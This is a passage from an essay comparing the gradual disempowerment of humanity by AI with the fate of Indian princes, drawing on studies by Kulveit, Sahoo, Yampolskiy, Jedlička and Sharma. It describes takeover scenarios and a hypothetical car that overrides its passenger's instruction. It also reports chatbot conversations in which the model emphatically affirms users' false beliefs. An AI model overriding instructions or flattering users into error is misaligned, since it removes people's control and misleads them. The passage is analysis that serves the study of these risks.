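The loss of power to AI could end in two ways. In what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps through shares or government payments, but their part in running society shrinks. Crime might fall and public services improve. Citizens would still vote and politicians would still pass laws, but the politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write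 them and what the existing ones meant. Ceremonial standing could matter only in this second future, because people need to be fairly safe and comfortable to enjoy it.

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and effective authority is the ability to settle what the decision will be. George V had only formal authority when he announced, on his ministers' advice, that India's capital would move to Delhi. Under relative disempowerment, whole electorates would also have only formal authority.

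Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests how people might be left with only ceremonial standing. He imagines governments that use very capable AI systems to deal with one visible crisis after another. Officials bypass human deliberation because it looks slow and expensive, and the people left out gradually lose the expertise to challenge the systems. Elections continue, and representatives ratify what the systems recommend. In his simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. These figures come from a short workshop paper and depend on the model's assumptions, so they are weak forecasts. The loss of expertise is easier to believe, given that Mysore's officials ran the state so fully after 1881 that the Maharaja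 had little to do but sign their papers.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter standard. In their account, permanent disempowerment begins when people have no realistic way to get their influence back, which could happen even if they survived and prospered. Handing decisions to AI is not enough, because people may still be able to overrule a system, replace it or change the rules under which it works. They also warn against treating such outcomes as established forecasts, because many of the scenarios depend on abilities that no AI system had shown when they wrote, or on social conditions that may never arise.

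### Monarchs, minorities and cattle

The comparison with monarchs is older than these papers. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes another writer's prediction that once some nations adopt machines as governments, competition will make human governments obsolete, though they might survive as "ceremonial figureheads, the way many monarchies did when their countries turned into democracies". The same writer went on to predict a world of intelligent carnivores and herbivores in which people would be the plants, so the figurehead role was not meant as a comfort.

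The comparison is also misleading about who gains power. When a monarchy became a democracy, one family lost power and millions of its subjects gained some. If an elected government became a figurehead, the voters would lose power along with their representatives, and no larger group of people would gain it.

Kulveit and colleagues use other comparisons. Their example for culture is the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are marginal within modern states even though many of their artists are flourishing with the help of modern tools and media. They compare people in the worst economic outcome to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. The first comparison is closer to relative disempowerment than a king is, because it concerns whole peoples rather than one privileged household. It also suggests that a group can have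 a rich life of its own and still have little say in what happens around it.

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under delegated control, it ignores what the passenger might want and drives to the gym, because a workout would do them good. He concludes that humanity "is either protected or respected, but not both", though he allows for compromises between the two.

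Ceremonial standing doesn't resolve this dilemma, because by respect Yampolskiy means doing what people say. Machines could protect people and treat them with great courtesy without giving them any more control, as when a car calls its passenger "sir" but takes him to the gym against his instructions.

### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI treat them too much like onlookers. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any in which a loss provokes people to organise and reverse it. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development and the American screenwriters who demanded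 rules on the use of AI in 2023. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also doubts that people everywhere would lose power in the same way, because Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions.

Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues dismiss the possibility of conflict too quickly, though he admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer him by suggesting that AI could give governments enough surveillance and policing to stop unrest before it grew. Still, Jedlička is probably right that a quiet decline is only one of several possible futures.

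The Indian case partly supports both sides. The revolt of 1857 ended the annexation of states, but it did not give the princes back their armies or their diplomacy. Jedlička imagines a division between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the new order, and radicals who oppose it. There was a similar division in 1857, when Hyderabad sided with the British and later got two districts back. Lord Canning held durbars for loyal Indians straight after the fighting. If this is any guide, resistance to AI might make ceremonial honours more likely, since anyone who wanted to calm a conflict would have a reason to offer them.

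### What chatbot users hand over

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give some evidence of how willingly people let AI judge and act for them in private life. They studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. They looked for those that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgments that were not really their own, or to actions that went against their values. They call this situational disempowerment.

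The researchers used two AI models to sort the conversations instead of reading them themselves. The first discarded plainly irrelevant ones, such as technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". People also rated a test set, and more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of theirs.

| What the model found | Share of conversations |
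|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against his own values | 0.018% |
| Severe signs of a vulnerable user | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Below 1% |

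Severe cases were therefore rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Usually the user proposed the false belief, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. In other conversations, people asked for the exact words to send to a partner and how many hours to wait before sending them.

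In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having adopted judgments or taken actions that were not their own. Some of those who had sent messages written by the chatbot regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me".

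Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what is good for people, but they also raise the possibility of "a robust human desire to defer". The ratings cannot settle this because each one covers a whole conversation, comes from someone who chose to give it, and does not show how that person would have rated a different answer. The team had interests on both sides. Anthropic led this study of its own product and used its own models as judges, while two of the four authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

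The study also leaves out most of what the princes lost. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values within it. A prince who knew what the British had taken and ran his palace as he thought right would easily meet this definition. The results therefore concern people's control over their own beliefs and choices, not their influence over governments or economies. Users who disliked the chatbot's advice could also stop using it, whereas a prince could not dismiss the British Resident.

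### Why it might be enough

Most writers on disempowerment want to prevent it, so the case for being content with ceremonial standing has to be pieced together. Its first point is that most people have little power to lose. A Maharaja who gave up his army had commanded it himself, whereas an ordinary voter is one of millions and almost never decides an election. Under relative disempowerment she would still vote, with about as much personal effect as before, and she might be richer and safer.

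She could also keep the kinds of standing and choice that seem to matter most day to day. Psychological studies suggest that everyday respect does more for happiness than income does, and that people who have plenty of choice in their own lives seek power less. A society run by machines could allow both, and the chatbot ratings suggest that many people would not miss some of the decisions they handed over. Their children would grow up with the arrangement and might find it normal.

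This is a reasonable argument about daily happiness, but it proves less about power. The Nizam who asked for Berar back in the 1920s had come to the throne fifty-eight years after his family lost the territory, so growing up with a loss does not guarantee that people accept it. Experiments have also shown that many people value making a decision for its own sake. One vote may do very little, but a government that can lose an election has to pay some attention to voters as a whole. A person could sensibly care about losing that protection even if she had never noticed her own share in it.

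### What the princes had that people might not

The princes kept their revenue and most of their authority at home. Owners of shares and land might be in a similar position under relative disempowerment, at least for as long as the law protected their property. People who lived on government payments would be more like the Mughal emperor on his Company pension. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have had to bargain with citizens because they needed their taxes, whereas a government that handed out the wealth created by AI would have economic power over its citizens.

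Domestic rule would be harder to reproduce than an income. One version would reserve certain decisions for people even when machines could make them faster. Sahoo proposes this for the most important choices in government, partly because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never practise it. If people really made those decisions, they would keep some effective authority, and their standing would not be only ceremonial. This condition could therefore hold between people and AI, but somebody would have to arrange it while people still had the power to insist on it.

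Britain also needed the princes' soldiers in both world wars and their support against Congress in the 1930s, and it made its largest concessions when it needed them most. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state that runs on AI will not need its people in this way. They compare such a state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can ignore most citizens because they do not depend on their taxes. Those governments do share the money with groups that could threaten them, such as the army and the elite.

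By the same logic, people would probably get their best terms while AI systems still depended on human workers, officials and soldiers, and those terms would be at risk afterwards. Lord Mountbatten dropped the princes quickly in 1947, when Britain was leaving India and had no more use for them. Developers might build AI systems to value people for their own sake, and if that worked, people would not need leverage. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making each system follow its designers' intentions would be enough, because competition between companies and between states could still push people aside. On present evidence, this condition looks the least likely to last.

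Princely rank was scarce, and it depended on other people ranking lower. Most princely states had no gun salute, and even a minor raja had subjects. If all humans held the same ceremonial rank above machines, it would not distinguish one person from another.

AI systems could play the part of the subjects, and some users have already tried this. Sharma and colleagues were looking for people who treated the chatbot as their superior, but they also found users who made it call them "Master" or play the servant. This was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations in that part of the study. But anyone can have as many of these servants as they like, so having them confers no rank. Scarce rank would have to come from other people, as it does in a club or a chess tournament. Contests like these could continue without any honours from AI, and they may be the most dependable source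 of standing in such a future.

Recipients also had to care about the giver's esteem. A knighthood was worth having partly because Queen Victoria ruled an empire and could refuse it. Praise from a chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone might still please people, as the ratings suggest, but it would probably mean less to them if they knew it was automatic.

More selective honours from an AI system might carry some weight, particularly if people came to regard the system as a better judge than themselves. But accepting such an honour would then mean accepting the giver as a superior, the same drawback the Nizam saw in the Star of India in 1861. Some people might regard the system this way, but they would already have accepted the inferiority that the ceremony was supposed to make easier to bear.

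Finally, the giver could take the honours back. The British reduced gun salutes, and the Indian Parliament abolished the princes' remaining privileges in 1971. The comparison with the princes only partly fits here, because people's formal authority would not come from AI. Voters and parliaments already have it under constitutions that people wrote. In this respect they would be more like the Mughal emperor, who remained the East India Company's nominal sovereign for decades after its troops took Delhi.

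The Mughal emperor's title still had enough force in 1857 for rebels to rally round it, and he lost everything when they were defeated. A powerless electorate's formal sovereignty might likewise be useful mainly to a faction that had its own AI systems and claimed to act for the people. Old rights can also keep a claim alive, as formal sovereignty over Berar did for the Nizams. But a right to overrule the machines would help only if people could still switch them off or replace them. People could also lose their formal rights, since Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to lose less by cutting back civil liberties once they no longer depend on citizens. The danger of revocation therefore seems likely to exist as it did in India, even though the machines would not have granted the rights.

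### If people were content

People might be content with all this for bad reasons. Kulveit and colleagues imagine cheap virtual worlds full of AI characters, and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind. Someone could enjoy both without knowing what was happening to society. The users who adopted false beliefs and rated the conversation highly are a small present-day example. Outsiders can also mistake quiet for contentment, as the British may have done with Duleep Singh.

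Contentment would be better evidence if people understood their position and could safely object to it. People who had lost power to AI could still ask for it back, as many princes did. But to show that they would freely keep the arrangement, they would need some way to change it, and then they would not be fully disempowered.

Even well-informed contentment would not make the loss acceptable to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity would suffer an enormous loss if it gave up directing resources towards ends of its own choosing, even if nobody's quality of life fell below its present level. Someone who cares only about how well lives go could reply that comfortable, happy people have lost nothing important, but she would still have to worry about whether the comfort would last. If AI systems later began to outbid people for land and energy, people who had given up control could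 not stop them. So she too has a reason to want people to keep some control, as insurance.

Whether people consent might matter more than whether they are content. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to put themselves under another's authority, and do not treat this as harmful in itself. By extension, a society might reasonably hand many decisions to AI if its members understood what they were doing and could take the decisions back, even if some of them were unhappy about it for years. If they could not take the decisions back, the first generation would also be consenting for everyone born later.

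A loss of power can also be acceptable when the losers hate it. Many former princes were no doubt bitter when Parliament ended their privileges. Their bitterness mattered, but their former subjects could now vote for that Parliament, and most of them had never had a vote under a Maharaja. If people lost power to AI, nobody would gain a vote in exchange, unless AI systems turned out to have interests that deserved one.
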